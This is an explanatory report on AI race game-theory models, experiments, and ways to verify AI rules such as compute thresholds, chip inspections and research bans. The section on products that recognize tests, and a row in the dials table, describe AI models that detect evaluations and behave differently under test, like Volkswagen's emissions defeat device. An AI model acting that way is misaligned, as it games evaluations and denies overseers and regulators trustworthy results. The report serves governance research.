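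Han and colleagues found that reciprocity, which people often use to solve such problems in repeated games, did not shift either boundary in a short race. They included a strategy that starts safe and then copies its rival's previous move. A developer using this strategy falls behind after a single unsafe round by its rival, and matching the rival's speed afterwards never closes the gap.

### What happens when inspectors find a violation

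The same model includes a simple form of monitoring, in which inspectors detect an unsafe developer with probability p_fo in each round. Customers then refuse the developer's products, so it earns nothing from the market in that round. It keeps its progress and can still win the prize.

In a short race this penalty hardly matters. In the main example, the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish, and the market is worth 4 per round. An unsafe developer that is 1.5 times as fast as its safe rival earns 150 per round from the prize and 2.4 from the market, before allowing for disaster. If inspectors caught it in every round, it would lose 2.4 out of 152.4, or about 1.6 percent. The gain is so much larger than the sanction that no detection probability can satisfy the deterrence condition. Han and colleagues also tried a longer penalty, in which a developer that is caught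 loses its market income in later rounds as well, and found that the boundaries did not move.

Detection would matter if developers caught violating the rules lost the prize. Suppose inspectors disqualify an unsafe developer at some point in the race with probability p, and nobody receives the prize it forfeits. Disqualification then has the same effect as a disaster. At a disaster risk of 0.6, safe behavior prevails between two developers once p exceeds 0.44, but with five developers p must exceed 0.85. So inspectors who can enforce a rule between two leading companies may not be able to enforce it among five.

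In long races, by contrast, developers compete mainly for the market, because the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round if it takes a million steps to reach. Without monitoring, developers that are always safe take over only if the disaster risk is above 0.64. If inspectors catch unsafe developers in about half of all rounds, safe developers take over even when there is no risk of disaster. Detection is this effective because an unsafe developer that is caught loses its income for the round and its safe rival gets the whole market.

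Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should concentrate on speed in short races and on monitoring in long ones. This contrast could mislead someone designing a rule, because a regulator has to identify unsafe developers before it can slow them down. Monitoring fails in the short race they model because the violations it finds bring only a trivial penalty.

### Punishments that slow the violator down

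*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) studies a sanction that does affect the lead. After a rival makes an unsafe move, a safe developer can slow the rival down in later rounds by giving up some of its own speed. For example, the safe developer might report the rival to the authorities or the media, or refuse to work with it.

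Suppose the race is 100 steps long and the punishment cuts the unsafe developer's speed from 1.5 steps per round to 0.5. If punishing slows the safe developer from 1 step per round to 0.7, it finishes after about 142 rounds, well before the violator, which needs 198. If punishing slows the safe developer by a full step per round, it stops moving and the violator still wins, but after 198 rounds instead of 67, which makes cheating less profitable.

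Punishment works best in the dilemma zone when it harms the violator a lot and the punisher little, but punishment that harms the punisher a lot also reduces unsafe behavior there if it is strong enough. When the punishment stops both developers completely, the punishing strategy has the advantage over the unsafe one throughout the zone. This differs from most models of cooperation, in which punishment works only if it harms the punisher much less than the violator. The result is encouraging for social contracts, because their strongest sanctions often hurt everyone. But the model doesn't address whether a developer would carry out a threat to halt its own work.

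In the compliance zone, punishment changes nothing because developers are already safe. In the innovation zone, it can do harm. At a disaster risk of 0.1, developers earn 0.675 each if all are unsafe and 0.5 if all are safe. If punishment is effective and has little downside for the punisher, developers that punish can still take over, and average earnings fall by about a quarter. The paper calls this over-regulation.

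Developers can avoid this problem by rewarding safe rivals, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff to speed them up, because this leaves the innovation zone unchanged. But rewards reduce unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone less than punishment does, unless they are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver. Developers that reward others also stay rare, because those that accept rewards without giving any do better. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards while the risk of a technology is unknown, and punishment once it is known to be high.

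### Punishing only those who break a promise

A regulator rarely knows which zone a technology is in. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) therefore let developers decide whether to expose themselves to punishment. Before the race, each developer can offer to commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. Only a developer that breaks the commitment can be punished, either by its rival or by an outside institution, so one that refuses to commit can act unsafely without being punished.

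In the innovation zone, most reckless developers refuse to commit, and because nobody punishes them, the benefits of fast development remain. In the dilemma zone, refusing brings no advantage, because the most successful strategy is to commit, keep the commitment and punish those who break it, but to be unsafe against anyone who will not commit. A developer that refuses therefore faces an unsafe rival and earns what developers earn when both are unsafe. Two developers that commit earn more, so others copy them.

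The advantage of commitments over blanket punishment depends on how well punishment works. When punishment is effective and easy to impose, blanket punishment suppresses unsafe development across much of the innovation zone, whereas commitments allow it to continue. When punishment is less efficient, blanket punishment leaves much unsafe behavior in the dilemma zone, and commitments reduce it. Some developers still commit and then break their word if punishment is weak relative to the burden of imposing it.

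The scheme, like Anthropic's 2026 policy, makes a developer's safety depend on what its rivals do. In the model, developers meet in pairs, so a developer that refuses to commit affects only its current rival. In a race among five companies, one refusal could release the other four from their promises. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more developers, but they leave the study of commitments among larger groups to later work.

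### What the models assume about detection

None of the three papers by Han and colleagues explains how anyone detects a violation. In the first, unsafe developers have a fixed probability of being found out, which they cannot lower by hiding. Inspectors cost nothing, and nobody accuses a safe developer. In the version with more than two developers, an investigation exposes either all the unsafe ones or none.

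The papers on punishment and commitments make a stronger assumption, that every developer sees its rival's previous move correctly. In the notation of the previous section, the detection probability p is 1, the false-alarm probability f is 0 and the delay is one round. A one-round delay is 1 percent of a 100-round race, but it would be 20 percent of a five-round race.

These papers compare sanctions while assuming that detection works, so they cannot show how much detection a sanction needs. False alarms would especially harm the strategies that perform best. A developer that mistook a safe rival for an unsafe one would slow both of them down for no reason.

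### People playing the race

The models also assume that developers copy more successful strategies. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, examined how people behave. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment. Each played a company competing against one other company.

In each round, both players chose a safe or an unsafe move. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Safe moves earned 1 point against a safe opponent and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while unsafe moves earned 2.4 and 2 respectively. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. Only a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability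 rose in proportion to the winner's share of unsafe moves, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that players would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their behavior in the race.

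The design may explain this. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays safe. A player who also always plays safe ends with 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from half of the prize. A player who makes a single unsafe move finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. With a maximum risk of 90 percent, that move carries a 10 percent risk of a setback, so the player's expected score is about 99 points. With a maximum of 60 percent, it is about 103. A small violation therefore raises the expected score by a large and similar amount in both groups.

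The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and its players behaved differently from the others. A figure caption in the paper reports more unsafe moves in the two groups with higher risk, but the discussion and regression estimates indicate fewer.

The finding in the title comes from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance. The clearest pattern was that players copied their opponents. In one analysis, the odds of a player making an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. The link was weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned, which allowed for differences between pairs, and it narrowly missed statistical significance for players whose own previous move had been safe.

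The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just made safe moves, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's first move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were somewhat more likely to make another. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title: a player who is behind may make an unsafe move if both players have just been safe.

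Fernández Domingos and Han did not test detection or sanctions. Players always saw their opponents' previous moves and positions, and could not punish each other. The setback was an accident, not a penalty imposed by an authority. But the experiment shows how people behave when everyone can see violations and nobody punishes them. In the first five rounds, 56 percent of players' moves were unsafe. Players tended to copy what they saw, so visibility may have spread unsafe behavior as well as safe behavior. The researchers suggest future experiments on monitoring, liability and coordinated slowdowns.

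### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Each model played against copies of itself, and they compared the resulting 60 sequences of moves per model with those of 340 people. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe moves ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite.

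Players with similar average rates of unsafe moves behaved differently. GPT-5.4-nano made unsafe moves 54 percent of the time, close to the human rate. The opponent's last move was the best predictor of a person's next move, but it did little to predict the model's. Claude Opus 5 almost always made unsafe moves when the risk was low and almost never did when it was high. People differed from one another much more than copies of any one model did.

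Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three to five players, using two OpenAI models. More competitors did not consistently lead to more unsafe moves. GPT-5-nano's moves were unsafe 16 percent of the time with three players, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. These figures are weak evidence against the prediction that competition makes safety harder to sustain, because adding players also changed the payoffs and the length of the instructions.

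The instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that its company's executive was very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised its share of unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. It is unclear how well the models understood the game, because the researchers checked this in detail only for an eighth model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. That model recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time.

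This study did not test detection or sanctions either. Its results suggest that language models would be poor substitutes for people in an experiment that did, because their response to a fine might depend on which model is used and on a sentence in the instructions.

### Changing the assumptions

The zones in the short-race model depend on several assumptions that may not hold for AI. The table shows how the zones' boundaries move when one assumption changes, while unsafe developers remain 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The first four rows follow from Han and colleagues' formulas, and the last two apply the same reasoning to assumptions they did not consider.

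| Assumption | All developers gain from safety when p_r is above | Safety takes over when p_r is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers, each bearing its own risk | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Five developers | 0.33 | 0.94 |
| A disaster also ruins the safe rival | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| A violator also loses market income in later rounds | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| Winning sooner is worth no more than winning later | 0 | 0.67 |
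| A disaster costs the public ten times the prize (first boundary includes the public) | 0.03 | 0.78 |

The dilemma zone exists in every row, even the third, where developers share the consequences of a disaster. A safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so it has little more to lose in a disaster, and sharing the consequences does not increase the unsafe developer's risk.

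The innovation zone is a far less robust result. It exists because the model assigns value to speed itself and includes only the developers' earnings. If the public gains nothing from getting a system a few months earlier, or stands to lose much more than the developers do, the zone shrinks to almost nothing. The objection that blanket punishment suppresses harmless innovation then applies to few technologies, though it is still a good one where mistakes do little harm and customers benefit from early access.

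Voluntary commitments let developers race when racing is better for them, which may be worse for everyone else. A law that applies to all developers avoids this problem, but it needs a regulator that can find violators who never agreed to inspection.

As long as the prize for winning is much larger than what a developer can earn during the race, the market penalty of losing those earnings will not deter it from breaking the rules, however reliably inspectors catch it. This is true regardless of how anyone values speed or counts public harm.

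## Writing the rule so that an outsider can check it

In the race models, every move is either safe or unsafe, and an inspector who looks can tell which. In practice, the rule has to define the difference. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) finds that no major framework for AI risk defines acceptable risk in measurable terms or explains how to verify compliance with such a limit.

To make a duty checkable, a drafter has to choose what to measure, the unit and the required value, and name the record in which the value appears. For example, a checkable version of the duty to test adequately before release might require the developer to give an outside evaluator the finished model at least 60 days before release, and then to release that same model. An outsider could check compliance using the handover and release dates and a digital fingerprint of the model (a short code that changes if anything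 in the file changes). But this version demands less than the original duty, because the developer would comply even if the evaluator did poor work for those 60 days.

### Seven dials compared

The table applies the same treatment to seven dials. The last two columns are judgments.

| Dial | Trace it leaves | Who can see it | How a developer could fake or reverse it | How closely it tracks danger |
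|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Chips, electricity use, cloud bills | Cloud provider, power company, chip seller | Split the run across sites, or reuse an existing model | Loosely, and less each year |
| Computing capacity open to one customer | Chip sales, rental contracts | Exporter, data center owner | Rent through shell companies or several sites | Very loosely, since harmless work counts too |
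| Length and scope of testing before release | Dates, results, model fingerprint | Outside evaluator, regulator | Choose easy tests, or build a model that recognizes them | Length loosely, scope closely if the tests are good |
| Share of compute spent on safety | Internal labels on computing jobs | The developer's staff | Relabel capability research as safety research | Fairly closely if the labels are honest |
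| Human approval of agent actions | Log of approvals with times | Developer, auditor with access to the log | Approve without reading, or switch approval off for an hour | Closely for agents in use, if reviewers understand the actions |
| Internet and tool access during training | Network settings, traffic logs, cables | Data center operator, inspector on site | Change a setting and change it back | Closely for accidents in training, hardly at all after release |
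| Bans on kinds of research | Code, experiment logs, staff, publications | Colleagues, auditor with access to the code | Rename the project, or run small experiments elsewhere | Closely if the ban covers the right research |

The measures that are easiest for outsiders to check tend to be the least informative about danger. Danger depends on what a system can do and how it behaves, but the software is in the developer's hands, and outsiders mostly see the chips, electricity and money used to build it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for its risk and training compute a very imperfect one, but recommends compute as a starting point because it is relatively easy to measure.

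The share of compute spent on safety has the opposite problem. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In a scenario where full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. These numbers follow from assumed risks, so they only illustrate how much the share might matter. Gan also points out that a cloud provider can tell training from customer service, but that safety research is harder to tell from capability research and may itself advance capability. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer had moved compute away from customers without learning which kind of research it went to.

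A rule about shares also needs a clear denominator. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, on controlling superintelligent AI. In Gan's scenario, computing capacity doubles every six months, so a fifth of today's stock would be little more than 1 percent of the stock two years from now.

When a rule requires human approval, an outsider can tell from the log if the approval was only a formality. A reviewer who approved 1,200 actions in an eight-hour shift had an average of 24 seconds for each. A rule could cap approvals per hour, but it couldn't ensure that the reviewer understood what the agent was about to do.

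A developer can switch off human approval, or switch on internet access, with a few keystrokes and undo the change before an inspector arrives. Yearly inspections would miss this, so the rule would have to require continuous records or a physical arrangement, such as a training cluster with no cable to outside networks. A setting applied in good faith can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the July 2026 break-in.

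Regulators can also let developers write their own rules and hold them to what they write. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI must write a safety framework with their own criteria for accepting risks. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), the EU's AI Office gets unredacted access to the framework within five business days of its confirmation. The office can then compare the company's conduct with its written commitment, but the company has chosen how demanding that commitment is.

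### Why regulators chose training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An outsider can calculate an upper limit on it from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore take about 53,000 chip-weeks. An inspector who has counted 1,000 of these chips at a site knows, without reading any code, that the site alone cannot complete such a run in six months.

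Heim and Koessler list six advantages of a rule based on training compute. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and therefore riskier. Training compute is easy to calculate, and developers can estimate it before training begins. The rule is hard to evade, because cutting compute usually cuts capability as well. Cloud providers can verify the figure without revealing trade secrets. The rule also spares small companies, because compute is expensive. In a race, the early estimate matters most, because the whole response window is still available.

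Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or expecting to reach it, and must explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The developer can contest the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no such risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. This is a sensible way to use a loose proxy, because an easily checked number determines which companies have to answer questions, and those companies, which hold the evidence, then bear the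 burden of proof.

Heim and Koessler recommend this kind of initial filter, but think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would use a compute threshold to trigger a pause. It argues that tests cannot cover every risk of an unfamiliar system, so they should be used only to adjust the threshold over time. The disagreement is partly about the consequences of wrongly catching a harmless model, which would mean some paperwork for the developer under a filter but the loss of the model under a pause. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider an approved safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) closer to the ideal, but they settled on compute as a stand-in because the field doesn't yet understand AI safety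 well enough.

California considered defining covered models by their capability, which is closer to danger than computation is, but dropped the idea. A May 2024 draft of Senate Bill 1047 covered any model that could be expected to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This definition would have kept pace with better algorithms, but developers could have disputed every borderline case. The final version used 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*). The governor vetoed the bill and questioned whether a law should be based on cost and computation rather than actual risks.

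### How a compute threshold wears out

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute required falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows what this range means for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Yearly reduction in compute needed | Time until a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today needs only 10²⁵ | Threshold needed in two years to cover what 10²⁵ covers today |
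|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 10²³ |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 2.8 × 10²¹ |

A regulator that reviews the number every year can keep up at the slow end, but at the fast end the threshold would soon be so low that it covered experiments as well as finished models. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took about 10²¹ operations or less to develop. It also argues that limits on compute may slow the erosion, because researchers need compute to develop better algorithms.

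Critics such as Sara Hooker conclude that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes this judgment with approval. Heim and Koessler reply that the erosion is gradual and that regulators can update the number. The European Commission can do this by delegated act, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* notes. But the European Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and by the fastest estimate the compute required falls almost threefold in that time. A drafter could avoid the delay by writing into the rule a yearly reduction that applies unless the regulator stops it.

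Barnett warns that lowering the threshold would require governments to monitor ever smaller clusters. Heim and Koessler warn that it would bring companies with fewer resources under the rule. They also see a case for raising the threshold if the models it covers turn out to be harmless.

A second problem is deciding which compute to count. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, the long first stage of training, because fine-tuning a language model afterward usually added about 1 percent more compute, and at most about 14 percent. They wrote before reasoning models became widespread. These models get much of their ability from later training and from longer computation on each answer. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the Act's threshold may not capture the source of these models' capabilities unless regulators stretch its wording. The Commission's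 guidelines do count fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

Developers can also build on existing models, for example through distillation, in which they train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that such reuse cuts the compute needed by up to a factor of 10. They recommend that regulators adjust for this, so a reused model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP could count as 2 × 10²⁵. They also proposed that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. The EU's test is more lenient. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original compute, according to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published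 ahead of 2 August deadline*.

Computation after training is harder to fit into a threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that a developer can usually train with 100 times less compute if it then uses 100 to 1,000 times more on each answer. Suppose an answer normally costs one cent. An equally good answer from the smaller model would cost $1 to $10, which is far too much for a public chatbot but cheap for a company that uses the model for its own research. The loophole therefore suits a developer that wants to get ahead in private. However, Barnett suggests that if dangerous capability takes a great deal of this computation, it may be possible only at large sites that inspectors already monitor.

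*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of trained models and finds that fifteen rely on existing commercial technology. None is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Regulators would also have to look at individual requests, which intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run.

The United States avoided these problems in a November 2026 export rule by limiting hardware. Exporters need a license if they know, or have reason to know, that advanced chips will go to a data center that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced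 Chips* (2026) explains that the rule adds up the capacity of linked data centers to stop customers from splitting their orders. 750 H100s would take about five months to perform 10²⁵ operations at full speed, or about 13 months at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The limit applies whatever the chips compute, so it also restricts harmless work.

### Distinguishability and integration

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use two properties of a technology to predict whether states can bring it under an agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, which depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability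 is low, but high integration makes that access more dangerous because they also learn about weapons and industries outside the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe examined 24 weapons technologies and found this pattern:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: few obstacles to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
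| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: states accept intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Its one agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has major verification problems.

To check an AI rule, an inspector has to tell permitted uses of chips from forbidden ones. Large clusters of AI chips are fairly easy to recognize, but their purpose isn't, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon. The chips are also deeply integrated into commercial and military work, so an inspector who examines what they are running may see trade secrets, customers' data and military projects. A ban on certain uses of chips therefore falls in the dead zone, where violations are hard to detect without inspections that could expose secrets.

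A limit on the quantity of chips or compute resembles the caps on warship tonnage in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930. Tonnage was a rough proxy for fighting power, but each country could check the others' tonnage with its own intelligence services.

Safety research is hard for an outsider to tell apart from capability research, because the researchers have the same skills, use the same computers and write similar code. An inspector who reads that code also learns the developer's most valuable secrets. Only large experiments are easier to spot, because they need many chips.

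Vaynman and Volpe expect that attempts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. Their argument concerns military AI systems, whose purpose is hidden in their code. They left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so none of their cases tests an agreement on chips. That omission gives little reason for optimism about chips, since they believe most of the technologies they left out would also belong in the dead zone.

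The history of missile control gives a better reason for hope, because it shows that military and civilian technology can become easier to tell apart. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, when Soviet military missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles stood in silos and the space rockets had become larger. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits. Chip designers could create a similar difference on purpose. Scher and Thiergart suggest making chips that can only run finished models, or linking groups of chips with connections that are fast enough for answering users but too slow for training a large model together.

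Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate behavior where they cannot regulate capabilities. They acknowledge that states would then respond only after the damage is done, which may be too late in a race.

### Checking a ban on research

If governments limit only chips, better algorithms will keep making the limit less effective. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore asks how governments could verify a ban on some kinds of AI research, but he leaves open which kinds.

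Eight H100s are enough for many of the experiments involved, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. They also need skills that few people have. Scher considers tens of thousands of people a reasonable estimate, which would make it possible to interview many of them and hard to recruit a team secretly. AI systems that do research themselves would remove this advantage.

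Scher lists 28 mechanisms: eight for secret projects, twelve for organizations that declare themselves, five for monitored chips, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. He says five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not verification in the usual sense. He ranks the mechanisms by informally weighing their costs and benefits, without field tests.

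He expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be most effective against secret projects. For declared organizations, he favors software that reviews code, monitors AI models' activity, and alerts a human only when it finds something suspicious. This protects trade secrets, but inspectors would need proof that the software had reviewed all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

Scher also sees special value in reviewing the methods that developers use for training on large, monitored clusters. A team that discovers a better algorithm at a small secret site will want to use it on a large cluster, where reviewers can check whether every relevant method was known before the ban. Reviewers would miss a violator with a large secret site of its own. Still, this suggests wording the rule as a ban on using new methods in large training runs, which is easier to check than a ban on discovering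 them.

Some research bans can be written as numerical limits. To prevent developers from building AI systems that automate AI research, Scher suggests that a rule might cap computer code at 5 percent of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of research ability. An inspector could check both numbers, but a low score is weak evidence of low ability because nobody can yet establish the most a model is able to do.

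Imperfect detection may be enough to stop most of this research. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most companies and investors obey the law. He calls the figure speculative.

### When the product recognizes the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while breaking the limits on the road. Regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published driving pattern. Volkswagen's software recognized the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed of the car and how long the engine had been running, and turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it turned them down, and the cars released up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to a September 2015 notice of violation from the US Environmental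 Protection Agency (EPA). About 482,000 cars in the United States had the software.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the difference by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them on ordinary roads. One of their two Volkswagens emitted 15 to 35 times the limit, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found they still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception only after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its next models.

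A week after its notice, the EPA told manufacturers it would add tests under conditions drivers might meet in normal use. The EU was already preparing road tests, which it required for new types of car from September 2017. At first, it allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in these tests. Since 2020, the European Commission has also been able to run its own tests on cars already on the market.

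AI evaluators face a similar problem. Scher notes that they lack methods that stay reliable as models get better at recognizing tests, so a good result can't prove a model is safe. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognize tests, but an AI model may learn to do so without anyone intending it. A rule requiring proof of intent would miss models that learned this way.

Evaluators could copy the road test by using the released product through ordinary customer accounts, at times the developer doesn't know, on tasks that resemble real work. This would catch frequent misbehavior, but if a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 secret tests have a 90 percent chance of missing it. A car's exhaust is much easier to check because it pollutes whenever the engine runs.

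### A checklist for the drafter

1. State the dial, the unit, the value and the record that shows it. If two honest inspectors could read the same record and disagree, rewrite the rule.
2. Make sure that someone other than the developer, such as a cloud provider or evaluator, holds a copy of the record.
3. Work out the cheapest way to satisfy the wording while keeping the benefit of cheating, and close it. For compute, check split runs, reused models and extra computation after training.
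4. Find out how fast a developer can reverse the setting. If it takes minutes, require continuous records or a physical barrier.
5. Use a loose proxy to decide whom to examine. Before using it to ban anything, estimate how many harmless models it would catch and how many dangerous ones it would miss.
6. Write in a date or formula for changing the value, and check that the procedure is faster than the technology.
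7. Limit what inspectors may see, and prefer quantities they can check without reading code or customers' data.
8. Test the product that customers actually get, and keep some of the tests and their timing secret.

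## Checking developers and data centers that have been declared

Suppose a rule bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP without a regulator's approval, and a company has declared a data center with 100,000 H100 chips. The inspectors know where the chips are but not what computations are running on them.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes examining the traces that training leaves in chips' memory to find out what the chips were used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 20 techniques and works out how to combine them. An inspection based on these proposals starts with paperwork.

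### The declaration

The company reports, in confidence, which AI chips it owns and what it has used them for. Baker and colleagues propose that the report also cover the company's models, training data, code and the intermediate results of its computations. The report gives inspectors specific claims to try to disprove. An agreement can also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, so inspectors don't have to prove what the company was hiding.

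A company can cheat in four ways. It can describe a run falsely, describe a forbidden run accurately and hope nobody notices, leave out some of the work at a declared site, or leave out a whole site, which inspectors need other methods to find. Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will choose the way least likely to be detected, so the weakest check roughly sets the detection probability for the whole system. If inspectors have a 78 percent chance of detecting a false description but only a 40 percent chance of detecting omitted work, a violator will omit the work, and the detection probability p will be 0.4.

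### Counting and sealing the chips

Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin physical checks immediately. They would visit the data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. In Shavit's version, inspectors choose chips at random and compare their serial numbers with the company's list to check that the company hasn't secretly resold any. They also look for damage, because most physical attacks on a chip's security features leave marks. A company that doesn't want inspectors in its building can remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site.

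Seals and tamper-evident cameras leave evidence when someone opens a server, though they don't prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses such cameras. It also checks facilities against their plans during construction, and the same practice could keep a company from building a hidden room for undeclared chips.

Chips could also prove their location remotely by answering signals from servers around the world, because the delay in each reply limits how far the chip can be from that server. This would reduce the need for visits, but anyone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. None of these checks shows what the chips compute.

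### Observing the workload

Training adjusts the billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how a model behaves. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each chip holds some of the weights. Shavit proposes that the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pause the chip at random moments, copy its weights to the company's own storage, and save a digital fingerprint of the copy for inspectors. The moments have to be random, or the company could swap in harmless weights just before each pause. Inspectors can't learn anything about the model from the fingerprint, but the company must later produce the weights that match it.

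Inspectors need to check only a sample of the chips. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 116,000 chip-days at full speed, so a company that spread it over a year would need a little over 300 chips, or 0.3 percent of the site's chips. Each randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3 percent chance of holding a trace of the run, and inspectors who check about 770 chips have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one trace. The company gains little by using twelve times as many chips for one month, because each chip inspectors check is then twelve times as likely to hold a trace.

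Larger runs are easier to catch. The table gives Shavit's figures for a 90 percent chance of detection no later than 30 days after the run ends, if each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average.

| Size of run (FLOP) | Example | Chips to inspect per year, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10²³ | GPT-3 | 24,300 |
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | PaLM | 2,980 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | Projected model | 771 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Projected model | 60 |

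These figures apply to runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit does not show a violation. A regulator can correct for this by planning its inspections around half the limit. Detection may also come late, since inspectors in the year-long example have only about a 17 percent chance of finding a trace in any one month.

Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could monitor 10 million chips worldwide for runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. But the number needed rises in proportion to the number of chips, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-center chips in 2023 alone. Monitoring 50 million chips the same way would take about 1,160 inspectors.

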